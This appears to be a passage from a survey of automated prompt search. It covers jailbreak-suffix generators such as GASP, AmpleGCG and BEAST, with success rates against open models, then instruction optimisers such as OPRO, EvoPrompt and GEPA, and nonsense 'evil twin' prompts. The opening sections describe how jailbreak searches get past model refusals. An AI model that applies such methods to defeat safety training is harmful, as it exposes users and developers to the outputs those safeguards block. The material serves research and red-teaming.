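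*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) first trains a generator on readable suffixes written by a model that doesn't refuse requests. The generator then writes a set of suffixes for each request, and a statistical model predicts which are worth testing on the target. A judge scores the target's replies, and further training makes the generator more likely to produce the suffixes that scored well. The method needs only the target's text output. At each stage, the search can only choose among suffixes the generator has already written, but the suffixes were much less effective without the search and the further training.

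In a survey of 52 people, 79% rated GASP's prompts the easiest to read and 16% chose AdvPrompter's. The table gives success rates on 100 new requests, judged by StrongREJECT:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one try | 22% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| AdvPrompter, one try | 48% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GASP, one try | 56% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| AdvPrompter, ten tries | 71% | 13% | 8% | 4% |
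| GASP, ten tries | 84% | 31% | 34% | 31% |

With one try each, GASP and GCG are about equal on the three Llama models, so making the strings readable didn't lower the success rate there. On AdvBench requests to Llama 2, however, GCG succeeded on 46% with one try and GASP on 24%, even though GASP's training requests came from AdvBench. GASP's best results need ten tries, and Basani and Zhang don't report what GCG would achieve with ten. They also report higher figures from their own judge, such as 71% on Llama 3 with ten tries. They had used that judge to guide the search and the training, so StrongREJECT's 34% is the safer estimate.

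### A better pool or more computation in advance

AmpleGCG's six minutes do not include the time needed to build it. Its training data came from GCG searches on 445 requests, which would have taken roughly 540 hours on one graphics card at the table's speed of about 1.2 hours per request. Training the generator took additional time. AmpleGCG therefore saves time over a separate GCG search for each request only after about 445 requests.

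AmpleGCG may never save computing time compared with the single search over many requests. That search took six hours, and anyone can reuse its 257 suffixes on new requests without searching again. About 30 of them succeeded on a typical request, compared with about 12 of 257 from AmpleGCG. AmpleGCG still had at least one working suffix for more requests (99% against 94%), probably because its suffixes differ more from one another and so are less likely to all fail on the same request. The gap was wider on a second set of requests, worded differently from the training data, where 200 AmpleGCG suffixes reached 99% and the 257 reused ones reached 80%.

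So the generator provides a more varied pool, but it took far more computation to build. The model that Kumar and colleagues trained from random weights learned only from the successful suffixes and still reached 78%, so most of the performance came from the earlier searches. Knowledge of ordinary text added 15 points.

BEAST is better evidence that a model's predictions are useful by themselves, because it involves no training on successful attacks. It beat GCG in the first minute on all four models in the table above, though only slightly on Llama 2.

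A 2025 method goes further and does without a search for each request. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a language model that can fill in text in any order. The program fixes the desired reply and has the model fill in a prompt $x$ that might have come before the reply $y$. By the rules of probability,

$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor favours prompts that resemble ordinary text, and the second favours prompts that make the reply likely. Both factors come from the diffusion model, so the samples will suit the target model only to the extent that the two models behave alike. The paper reports that a small number of samples tends to include prompts that work on a variety of black-box models. The method does not need a collection of successful attacks, but it relies on a diffusion model that took a large amount of computation to train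 on ordinary text.

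## Language models that rewrite whole instructions

Most of the searches so far change or add one token at a time. A program can instead have a language model write whole instructions in ordinary English and keep the ones that work best. Researchers use this approach mainly to raise a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. The methods share a loop:

1. A language model, here called the proposer, writes one or more instructions.
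2. The target model answers a set of questions with each instruction in its prompt, and the program scores the answers.
3. The program puts the best instructions, their scores or the target's mistakes into the proposer's next prompt, and returns to step 1.

The proposer and the target can be the same model. The loop needs no gradients or token probabilities, so it works through an interface that returns only text. The methods differ mainly in the information given to the proposer.

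### Guessing the instruction from examples

APE shows a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks which instruction would produce them. For "cat, cats" and "box, boxes", a good answer would be something like "Make the word plural". APE scores every proposed instruction on a few questions, drops the poor ones and tests the rest on more questions, so most of the computation goes to the promising ones.

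Zhou and colleagues tried this on 24 small language tasks, with InstructGPT (a 2022 OpenAI model) as the target and 50 instructions per task by default. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 0.810 on test questions and human-written ones scored 0.749. On 21 further tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, APE's instruction roughly matched or beat the human-written one on 17. An earlier method that used the proposer's guess without testing alternatives did worse than APE on all 24 small tasks, so much of the benefit comes from step 2.

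Step 3 added little. When Zhou and colleagues asked for variations on the best instructions, the average quality stopped improving after about three rounds and the best instruction usually stayed the same, so they left the repetition out of their standard method.

### Showing the proposer earlier scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gained much more from repetition by giving the proposer more information. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), gives the proposer the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and three example questions. The proposer writes eight new instructions per step, for up to 200 steps.

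In one comparison on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the proposer wrote 50 instructions at once without this feedback, and none beat the starting instruction's test accuracy of 60.8%. With feedback, it found an instruction that reached 76.3% within five steps, or 40 instructions. Hiding the scores or the example questions made the search worse. Zhou and colleagues may have seen less benefit because their proposer saw no scores and their first instructions were already about as good as human ones.

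OPRO uses a lot of computation, since a full run on GSM8K tests 1,600 instructions on about 260 problems each, or roughly 420,000 answers. Its best-known instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", gave Google's PaLM 2-L an accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the standard human prompt, "Let's think step by step". The comparison favours OPRO somewhat, because Yang and colleagues report whichever instruction had the highest test accuracy. On another Google model, text-bison, OPRO's best instruction scored 68.5% and the best existing prompt scored 65.6%.

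OPRO also searched for instructions for the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, using a fifth of each task's questions. Its instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the questions used in the search than on the test questions.

An instruction's score can also be hard to predict from its meaning, so even instructions proposed by a model that is good at English still have to be tested. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%.

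### Combining two prompts

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to perform the crossover and mutation steps of a genetic algorithm. A language model can combine the ideas of two instructions in a grammatical sentence, which cutting and joining them at random points can't reliably do.

Here is one step on a film-review task, with invented prompts and scores. The population has four prompts, which classify 78, 74, 70 and 61 of 100 reviews correctly. The program draws parents with probability proportional to their scores. Suppose it picks the first two:

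- **Parent A (78):** "Decide whether this review is positive or negative."
- **Parent B (74):** "Read the whole review and judge the writer's overall opinion."
- **Combined child:** "Read the whole review and decide whether the writer's overall opinion is positive or negative."
- **Child after mutation (83):** "Read the review to the end, then decide whether the writer would recommend the film. Answer positive or negative."

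The program scores only the mutated version, so it would not detect a mutation that made the child worse. It makes three more children in the same way, and they score 76, 72 and 55. It then keeps the top four of all eight prompts, which score 83, 78, 76 and 74. Both parents survive, and the average rises from 70.75 to 77.75. Part of that rise may be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about four points.

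A second version of EvoPrompt is based on an algorithm called differential evolution. The language model finds where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, incorporates them into the best prompt so far, and combines the result with a fourth prompt. The new prompt replaces the fourth if it scores higher.

Guo and colleagues tested both versions on 31 datasets: seven classification tasks, two writing tasks and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They used ten prompts and ten rounds, which comes to about 20,000 requests for a classification task with 200 development questions. On the seven classification tasks, the target was Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The second version averaged 77.1% on test questions, APE 73.7% and one set of human-written instructions 69.7%. (The last two are averages of the paper's scores for each task; its own averages are slightly higher.)

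Half of EvoPrompt's gain over the human instructions comes from one task, telling subjective from objective sentences. The human instruction scored 49.75% there, no better than guessing, and EvoPrompt's scored 75.55%. EvoPrompt gained at most 1.5 points on three sets of reviews with two possible labels, where the human instruction already scored around 90%.

The most quoted figure, a gain of up to 25% on BIG-Bench Hard, is the largest gain on any single task. On average, the first version gained 2.5 points over "Let's think step by step" and the second gained 3.5. Guo and colleagues ran each search on GPT-3.5 only once. They also took the development questions from the test set, which would inflate the gains if those questions stayed in the final test.

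Yang and colleagues found that EvoPrompt lowered accuracy on GSM8K when it began with two generic prompts, such as "Let's solve the problem". They attributed the drop to the lack of example questions, which left the model that proposes new prompts without enough information to identify the task. In Guo and colleagues' original EvoPrompt experiments, the starting prompts described the task. On a five-way sentiment task, even starting from the ten worst of these prompts gave 48% to 49% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the ten best.

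The instructions EvoPrompt selects are readable but don't always make sense. On the same sentiment task, the best one told the model to have a friend evaluate the film. It scored 52.3%, compared with 42.9% for a plain description of the task.

### Evolving the instructions for mutation

EvoPrompt always asks for mutations in the same words. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let those words evolve too. Each task prompt $P$ has its own mutation prompt $M$, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". The language model produces a new task prompt from the two together, and sometimes a new mutation prompt from $M$ and a further fixed instruction $H$:

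$$P' = \text{LLM}(M+P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H+M).$$

The program compares two members of the population on 100 random training questions and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A mutation prompt survives if the task prompt attached to it does well, since it has no score of its own.

On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% and OPRO reached 80.2%. This difference is small compared with the differences between test set-ups. For example, Yang and colleagues measured APE's prompt, a longer variant of "Let's think step by step", at 58.8% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L. Fernando and colleagues report 77.9% for APE's prompt on the same benchmark with a model of the same name. Several other baselines in their table come from an older OpenAI model, so those comparisons mix the effect of the prompt with that of the model.

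### Written diagnoses of failures

The proposer can learn from a score that an instruction failed on some questions, but not why. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) describes PE2, a method that shows the proposer the wrong answers and asks how the prompt could have caused them. Yang and colleagues had also tried adding mistakes to OPRO's prompt, with little effect. They concluded that wrong answers alone don't contain enough information.

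*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer much more information. The proposer receives the target's full reasoning on a small batch of questions, a record of any searches or other tools the target used, and written feedback such as compiler error messages. It uses these to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the instruction. If the new instruction does better on the same batch, the program scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

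GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from all those that have the top score on at least one validation question, leaving out any that another prompt makes redundant. It more often picks prompts that lead on many questions. Suppose one prompt answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60, but only the second gets ten questions about dates right. A search that always revises the best prompt would abandon whatever helped with dates, while GEPA would keep the second prompt as a candidate. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always revising the best prompt and 54.0 for keeping the best four.

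The main experiments covered six tasks, including competition maths, following detailed instructions and answering questions that require several searches. The table gives average scores on test questions:

| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, which also adds worked examples to the prompt | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad, which also uses written feedback | not tested | 59.1 |
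| GRPO, reinforcement learning that changes the weights | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 scored runs of the system per task. GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them to validate new prompts. GRPO scored higher on one of the six tasks, a set of competition maths problems called AIME, with 38% compared to GEPA's 32%.

The largest gains came on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one document. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69. The system runs one search, summarises the results and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's prompt adds that the first search has already used the original question and that the second should look for what is still missing. A person who knew the system could have written that too,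 so part of the gain comes from supplying information the starting prompt left out.

The same search can also make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to search for an instruction that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME without contradicting the task. The resulting instruction had facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins scattered among ordinary directions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. So the prompt mainly disrupted how the model reported its answers, and the experiment doesn't show that it made the model worse at mathematics.

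### Whether the gains hold up

Gains have been smaller and less consistent in tests on newer models. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two recent open models, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 test problems from the maths benchmark MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. It improved neither model on HotpotQA, where it returned the starting prompt for Qwen.

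This doesn't contradict the original HotpotQA result, because Giummarra and colleagues put the relevant documents in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. Their models didn't have to write search queries, so they couldn't use the advice that had helped most in 2025. The researchers also suggest that these reasoning models already do what such prompts used to instruct models to do, such as break a question into steps and answer briefly.

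Even the maths gains have different causes. DeepSeek improved mostly because more of its runs finished with a complete answer in the required format. Qwen solved more problems even among runs that finished under both prompts.

Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed before the question. On HotpotQA with Qwen, its best edit raised the score on the selection questions from 62.0 to 77.6, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, a gain of 6.0 points during the search shrank to 0.4 on the test. To see how much selection bias could explain, they simulated a search through 20 candidates that were no better than the original. The best of the 20 typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. GEPA's maths gain with DeepSeek was larger than 95% of the chance gains in a matching simulation, and it carried over to the test.

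Weak starting prompts make the gains look larger. *ESPO* (2026) compares a newer method with GEPA on seven benchmarks, starting from a deliberately poor prompt. The newer method averages 74.7% and GEPA 70.9%. In a further test on GSM8K, Qwen3 32B scores 15.0% with the poor prompt and 91.4% with the prompt the newer method produced. A prompt can't teach a model that much arithmetic, so the poor prompt must have kept the model from using, or properly reporting, what it could already do.

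These methods have less room to improve a prompt that is already good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to hand-written prompts for a model that checks another model's use of tools. The two scores rose from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%, while the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. In a pilot experiment by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved on a carefully written prompt. The researchers then chose one-line starting prompts to leave the methods something to improve. That is a reasonable way to study how a search works, but it overstates the benefit to someone who already has a good prompt. The search may still save a lot of work for people without one.

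A prompt fitted to one model may also be a poor choice for another. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts raised the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search, from 91.7% to 100% on algebra and from 88.9% to 94.4% on science questions. But hand-written prompts did better than GEPA's on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on algebra with GLM 5. All of these differences are uncertain because the tests may have been small. The published scores are consistent with only 36 questions per test, which would mean that DeepSeek gained three questions in algebra and two in science. Agrawal and colleagues had found better transfer. Prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points over the simple starting prompts.

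A good proposer may also need to be a strong model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports that small models are limited in this role. Zhou and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fewer good instructions, though testing enough instructions usually turned up a good one. Larger models were still cheaper overall, despite costing more per token. On a harder task, half the instructions from even the study's best proposer were off-topic. More recent small models seem good enough for some purposes, since GEPA's gains on Qwen3 8B came from prompts the same model had written.

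### What the proposer would never write

As with BEAST, the pool of candidates is tiny compared with all token strings of the same length, because a language model rarely writes implausible text. The examples and scores in the proposer's prompt narrow the pool further to instructions that suit the task. EvoPrompt therefore needs to test only about 110 prompts and a full OPRO run only 1,600, far fewer than GCG's 256,000 suffixes.

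A programmer can narrow the pool of possible prompts further with a grammar, a set of rules for building prompts from approved parts. If a prompt must contain a role, a task description, a method, a warning and an answer format, with ten versions of each, there are only 100,000 possible prompts. A genetic algorithm can then swap whole parts without breaking a sentence, but it can't find any wording that the programmer left out.

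The proposer has a similar limitation, because it rarely writes strings of unrelated words. If it gave each of the five unrelated words in AutoPrompt's film-review prompt a probability of one in 10,000 (an invented figure), it would write the whole string about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A search over readable instructions will miss such strings and most GCG suffixes, however well they work.

Searches over tokens work poorly on long prompts. A prompt of 1,599 tokens, like the one in *Reinforced Agent*, allows about 51 million single-token swaps. Few of them would add anything useful, because a new piece of advice needs many tokens that make sense only together. A language model that rewrites the prompt can add a whole paragraph of advice in one step.

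## Nonsense strings that carry usable instructions

To find out which continent a place is on, a person might write the prompt "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where [X] is the place and the model fills in [Y]. AutoPrompt's search produced "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", and the open model OPT-1.3b gave more right answers with that. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), which gives this example, compared human-written prompts with AutoPrompt's five-token strings on 24 kinds of fact. The human-written prompts averaged 28.8% accuracy and AutoPrompt's strings averaged 46.1%.

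AutoPrompt fitted its strings to about 1,000 training examples for each kind of fact, while nobody had tuned the human prompts to the model. The 17-point gap may therefore come more from the search than from the strings being nonsense. Still, requiring prompts to be readable does seem to make them less effective. Kervadec and colleagues cite a finding by Deng and colleagues that RLPrompt's prompts worked less well when the search had to keep them closer to ordinary language.

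It is still odd that a model trained to continue human writing gets anything useful from "sequelsStationrough".

### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for "evil twins", nonsense strings that have the same effect on a model as a particular readable prompt. They had the model write 100 replies to the readable prompt, then used GCG to search for another string that made those replies likely.

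The aim is to match the whole range of replies. Write $p^*$ for the readable prompt, $p$ for a candidate string and $d$ for a reply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two prompts' output distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big].$$

It is zero only if every reply is equally likely after both prompts. Nobody can average over all possible replies, so the method averages over $n$ sampled ones:

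$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\log P(d_i\mid p)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. Minimising the rest means finding the string that makes the sampled replies most likely. This is the usual loss, summed over 100 target strings instead of one.

Suppose a prompt produces reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and the sample contains eight As and two Bs (all numbers invented). One candidate string gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.20, while another gives A 0.95 and B 0.01. The second string produces A more often but almost never produces B. The estimated divergence is 0.11 for the first string and 0.46 for the second, so the search ranks the first string higher.

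Melamed and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts with Vicuna-7B. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompts. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The twin, a string of fragments that included "bund", "cation of stars" and "efect", had a divergence of 4.4. If the reply were 100 tokens long, each token would be on average about 15% less likely under GPT-4's guess than under the original prompt, and about 4% less likely under the twin.

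GCG did much better when it started from GPT-4's guess, beating that guess on 92% of prompts, compared with 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Many of the twins show signs of that readable starting point. One original prompt is a request for an opinion on problems that could "arise from using AI". Its twin contains "caused" and "use", which appear in GPT-4's guess but not in the original. So some of the meaning in these strings may be left over from a sentence that the search scrambled.

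Penalising unlikely text during the search, to make the twins more readable, made them less accurate copies. The penalised search did better than the unpenalised version on only 30% of prompts. Banning the roughly 15,000 tokens that don't occur in an English corpus made no clear difference, so the Cyrillic letters and accents in the twins aren't necessary.

The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated whether replies to 100 twins answered the original prompts, and gave its top rating to 71% of Vicuna-7B's replies, 75% of Gemini Pro's, 62% of its own and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, although a different model should do much worse if the twins relied on quirks of Vicuna's weights. Its result would make sense if it was interpreting the garbled text.

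### Facts and sums in scrambled form

A twin could match a prompt's replies just by getting the topic and style right. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by rewriting short passages as gibberish and asking models ordinary questions about them. One set described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other came from 100 easy school maths problems, where a wrong number usually means a wrong answer.

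The search began by shuffling the words of the passage and inserting special characters. It then swapped tokens as GCG does, looking for a string from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the original passage. The questions played no part in the search. The table gives average accuracy for five other models, including GPT-4o:

| | Invented facts | Easy maths |
|---|---|---|
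| Original passage | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised gibberish | 80% | 54% |

The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on the first task and 61.6% on the second. (Duan and colleagues attribute these figures to all the models they tested, but they fit only the five in the table. Adding the two models used in the search changes them to about 86% and 57%.)

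The middle row, which shows the effect of shuffling alone, matters most for interpreting the result. After shuffling, models kept 55% of their accuracy on invented facts and 30% on maths, so the search added 27 points to the first figure and about 31 to the second. The invented-facts task was also fairly easy to pass by copying a word from the passage, because an answer only needed to contain the right keyword.

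Duan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions and answers, with the instructions rewritten as optimised gibberish and the answers left in English. On one collection of benchmarks, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8% after this training, compared with 76.0% after training with readable instructions, 62.7% with random tokens as the instructions and 63.1% with no instructions. Random tokens are just as unreadable, so the optimised gibberish must have contained something the model could connect with the answers.

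A further test suggests that models can get better at reading such text. Four models fine-tuned on garbled maths problems averaged 31.8% on new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% when the same models were fine-tuned on readable ones. The search must garble text with some regularity, or the models could not have learned to read it better.

### Surviving keywords

The simplest explanation is that the strings still contain the important words. Duan and colleagues' gibberish version of a sentence about a company's share price includes "stock", "price", "last", "week" and "20". They concede that the strings always contain words from the original, and that the results were much worse when they kept those words out of the search. When they deleted tokens one at a time, deleting a word that came from the original passage usually changed the model's internal state more than deleting an added token.

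Keywords from the original prompt can also appear in another language. Melamed and colleagues' twin for "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", where "két" is Hungarian for "two".

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) presents evidence that seems to count against the idea that these strings work through keywords. Cherepanova and Zou used GCG to find 20-token strings, which they call LM Babel, that make a chat model write a chosen sentence. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the sentence, and strings that shared more tokens with it were not clearly more successful.

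But that count leaves out translations and near matches. One string was supposed to make Vicuna-7B write "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza". The string contains "Mosk", "finishing", "Russian", "Studio" and "zweiten", which is German for "second". Vicuna got everything right except the band, so the string counts as a failure even though it conveyed most of the sentence.

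Keywords aren't always enough. Another string, for a sentence about a man called Eric and his mortgage, includes "officially", "Eric now", "with an opp" and "mortorage", but Vicuna replied to it with an article about cleaning services.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested what each token contributes. They took 208 ten-token strings, each of which made Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, write a particular phrase exactly. They deleted tokens for as long as the output stayed the same, then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. They found four sorts of token:

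- **Useless tokens.** About a fifth could go without changing the output. These were often digits, punctuation or bits of code, and were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places.
- **Fillers.** Hundreds of unrelated tokens would do instead, but something had to be there.
- **Key tokens.** Only a few replacements worked, usually with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".
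- **The last token.** The search could hardly ever remove or replace it.

Melamed and colleagues found evidence against a similar idea, that a few important words drive the output and the rest are junk. Replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word generally disturbed the twins more than it disturbed readable prompts.

The two results can be reconciled. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiment, the median token had only 15 working replacements out of 10,000, so almost any single replacement, including an unknown-word marker, would change the output, even for a token whose meaning doesn't matter much. The fragility of LM Babel is also consistent with some tokens being useless. Removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of the strings, and if about a fifth of tokens are useless, a random deletion should break a string about 80% of the time.

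Token order matters too, so the strings aren't just lists of keywords. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled a string's tokens, the output had almost nothing in common with the original string's output, and keeping the last token in place helped only slightly. Shuffling may have this effect because it splits words that the vocabulary stores in pieces, since neighbouring tokens in these strings tended to appear in their more natural order.

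### Associations learned from web pages and code

A token can be useful without being about the subject of the output, if it often appeared near that kind of text in training. LM Babel strings for sentences from Wikipedia often contain "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although those tokens never occur in the sentences. Strings for news headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". These tokens seem to indicate what sort of document the model is continuing.

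The importance of the last token fits this account. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked up pairs of neighbouring tokens in Pythia's training text. Most pairs inside the nonsense strings never occurred there, but the pair formed by a string's last token and the output's first token was about as common as pairs in normal writing. A nonsense string that ends in "where" can lead naturally into "he was arrested". AutoPrompt's film-review prompt ends in "totally", which fits well before a blank meant for "fantastic" or "terrible".

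The punctuation may also be informative, since many strings contain brackets and fragments of wiki markup or code. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing all punctuation broke 97% of successful strings, but changing any two or more tokens broke over 90%, so the punctuation result is weaker evidence than it seems.

The researchers also checked whether the strings have any structure. LM Babel was as surprising to the model as random tokens, as measured by perplexity. Conditional entropy, which is meant to measure how hard it is to guess a token from the one before it, was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for LM Babel and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, the optimised strings are more ordered than random ones, by about a fifth of the distance to natural text. Some of that order may have nothing to do with meaning. Every search began with 20 exclamation marks, and any that survived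 would make the strings more predictable, as would repeated use of a few tokens such as "wiki".

Nonsense strings can steer a language model only if it has been trained. Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, and the resulting prompts got almost no answers right. If the strings worked merely because a large network can be pushed towards any output, they should have worked on untrained networks too.

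### A separate pathway for strange input

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models process unnatural text along different internal routes than natural text. They recorded which units in the models' feed-forward layers became active for three types of prompt: human prompts, AutoPrompt strings and soft prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A simple classifier could also distinguish any two types using the activity in any one layer.

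When two human prompts about the same kind of fact activated more of the same units in OPT-1.3b, the model's answers to them agreed more, with a correlation of 0.60. For a human prompt paired with an AutoPrompt string, this correlation was 0.13. The model can thus give the same answer to both kinds of prompt without using the same units.

The researchers then asked what the most distinctive units normally respond to. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, including many that mark sentence structure. In the smaller model, OPT-350m, units typical of AutoPrompt strings responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". Only four units per model met the criteria for this second group. Looser criteria gave similar results, but the evidence for a special circuit is still weak.

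We would also expect different activity from any two very different kinds of text. A French prompt would presumably activate different units from an English one, and we wouldn't conclude that the model understands only one of them. A difference in how the model behaves when given nonsense prompts and ordinary ones would be more telling, but tests so far mostly haven't found one.

Kervadec, Franzon, Baroni and Rakotonirina tested this in 2024 by applying the same deletions and replacements to ordinary English text. On average, they could remove 61% of the tokens without changing what Pythia wrote next. The last token was again the most important, and the text contained both fillers and key tokens. Many of the shortened prompts read like telegrams or lists of unconnected words. PromptQuine, a method from 2025, uses an evolutionary program to search for prompts by deleting tokens and keeping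 the versions that work best.

So a model needs much less grammar than people use. Evil twins may look strange to us mainly because the search leaves out the parts that the model would ignore. The evidence is thinner for chat models. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested only one, OLMo-7B-Instruct, and just 27% of its nonsense strings contained a token that could be removed, compared with 60% to 86% for the other five models.

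### The number of strings available

Perhaps the strings need no meaning, and there are so many of them that some are bound to produce any given output by accident. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with which states a system can be steered into. They call an output reachable if some prompt of a given length makes it the model's most likely continuation.

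"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" describes a search for up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia excerpt of 8 to 32 tokens, would make a chosen token come next. When the target was the actual next token in the article, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models tested. For the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets chosen evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the success rate on Falcon-7b was 46.43%.

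The last result is surprising because most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense after a given piece of text. Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely to come next. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens didn't need longer prompts than likely ones. The search can miss prompts that work, so the true rates may be higher.

In these experiments, the Wikipedia text came between the added tokens and the output. A well-chosen last token therefore can't explain these results, though it may explain the results for many evil twins.

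Counting makes the high rates less mysterious. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, so there are

$$65{,}536^{10}\approx 1.5\times10^{48}$$

ten-token prompts and only 65,536 possible next tokens. That is an average of about $2\times10^{43}$ prompts for each output. An average doesn't guarantee that every token has even one, but it leaves a lot of room for accidents.

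Long outputs, by contrast, far outnumber short prompts. If a model always picks the most likely token, each prompt has exactly one continuation, so with a vocabulary of 32,000, the 20-token prompts can produce at most one in $3\times10^{22}$ of all possible 25-token outputs. Cherepanova and Zou's search succeeded for fewer than 3% of random target strings of various lengths. It did far better with real sentences, although length mattered there too. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate was 91% for sentences of up to ten tokens and below 20% for those of more than 22.

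Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model that moves information between positions. Let $Y_\perp$ be the part of the layer's output at some position that points away from the desired direction when there is no added prompt. No prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output if

$$\lVert Y_\perp\rVert > k\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the size of the embeddings and the fixed text. Each extra token raises the limit by the same amount, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs out of reach. A full model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

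There are so many possible strings that one that works is likely to exist, but this doesn't explain why the strings that searches find so often contain "Ireland" for an output about Ireland. In a search that makes one swap at a time, this is probably because adding a related word usually lowers the loss immediately, while ten unrelated tokens that happen to work together don't lower it until most of them are in place.

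### Encoding a meaning or shifting probabilities

A string can improve a model's answers without describing the task. The Antarctica prompt may be an example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "Lavoisier Island" the model gives "Antarctica" a probability of 0.2% and "Europe" 0.01%, with the rest on words such as "is". If a string makes the names of all continents 1,000 times more likely relative to other words, "Antarctica" rises to about 65% and "Europe" to about 3%. After "Bavaria", the same string would make "Europe" the most likely answer. The model already links each place with its continent, so the string only has to favor continent names over other words.

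The word "Antarctica" could also make the model more likely to answer "Antarctica", which would raise accuracy if many of the test places were there. An average score can't separate these possibilities.

Random strings are the clearest case of a prompt changing a model's output without containing a message. *Strings from the Library of Babel* put random tokens between the text and the answer in classification prompts, and found that the best of them could compete with optimised prompts. The tokens were drawn without reference to the task, so nobody could have encoded the task in them. The good ones presumably correct some bias in how the model chooses between labels, and testing identifies them.

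Duan and colleagues' maths passages are the best evidence on the other side. A general shift towards numbers wouldn't give a model the information that one sea creature has 14 arms and seven others have five each. The passages also worked when neither the question nor the model had been used in the search. Most of the meaning came from surviving words, but the models had to connect the words correctly, and the search made this easier than shuffling did.

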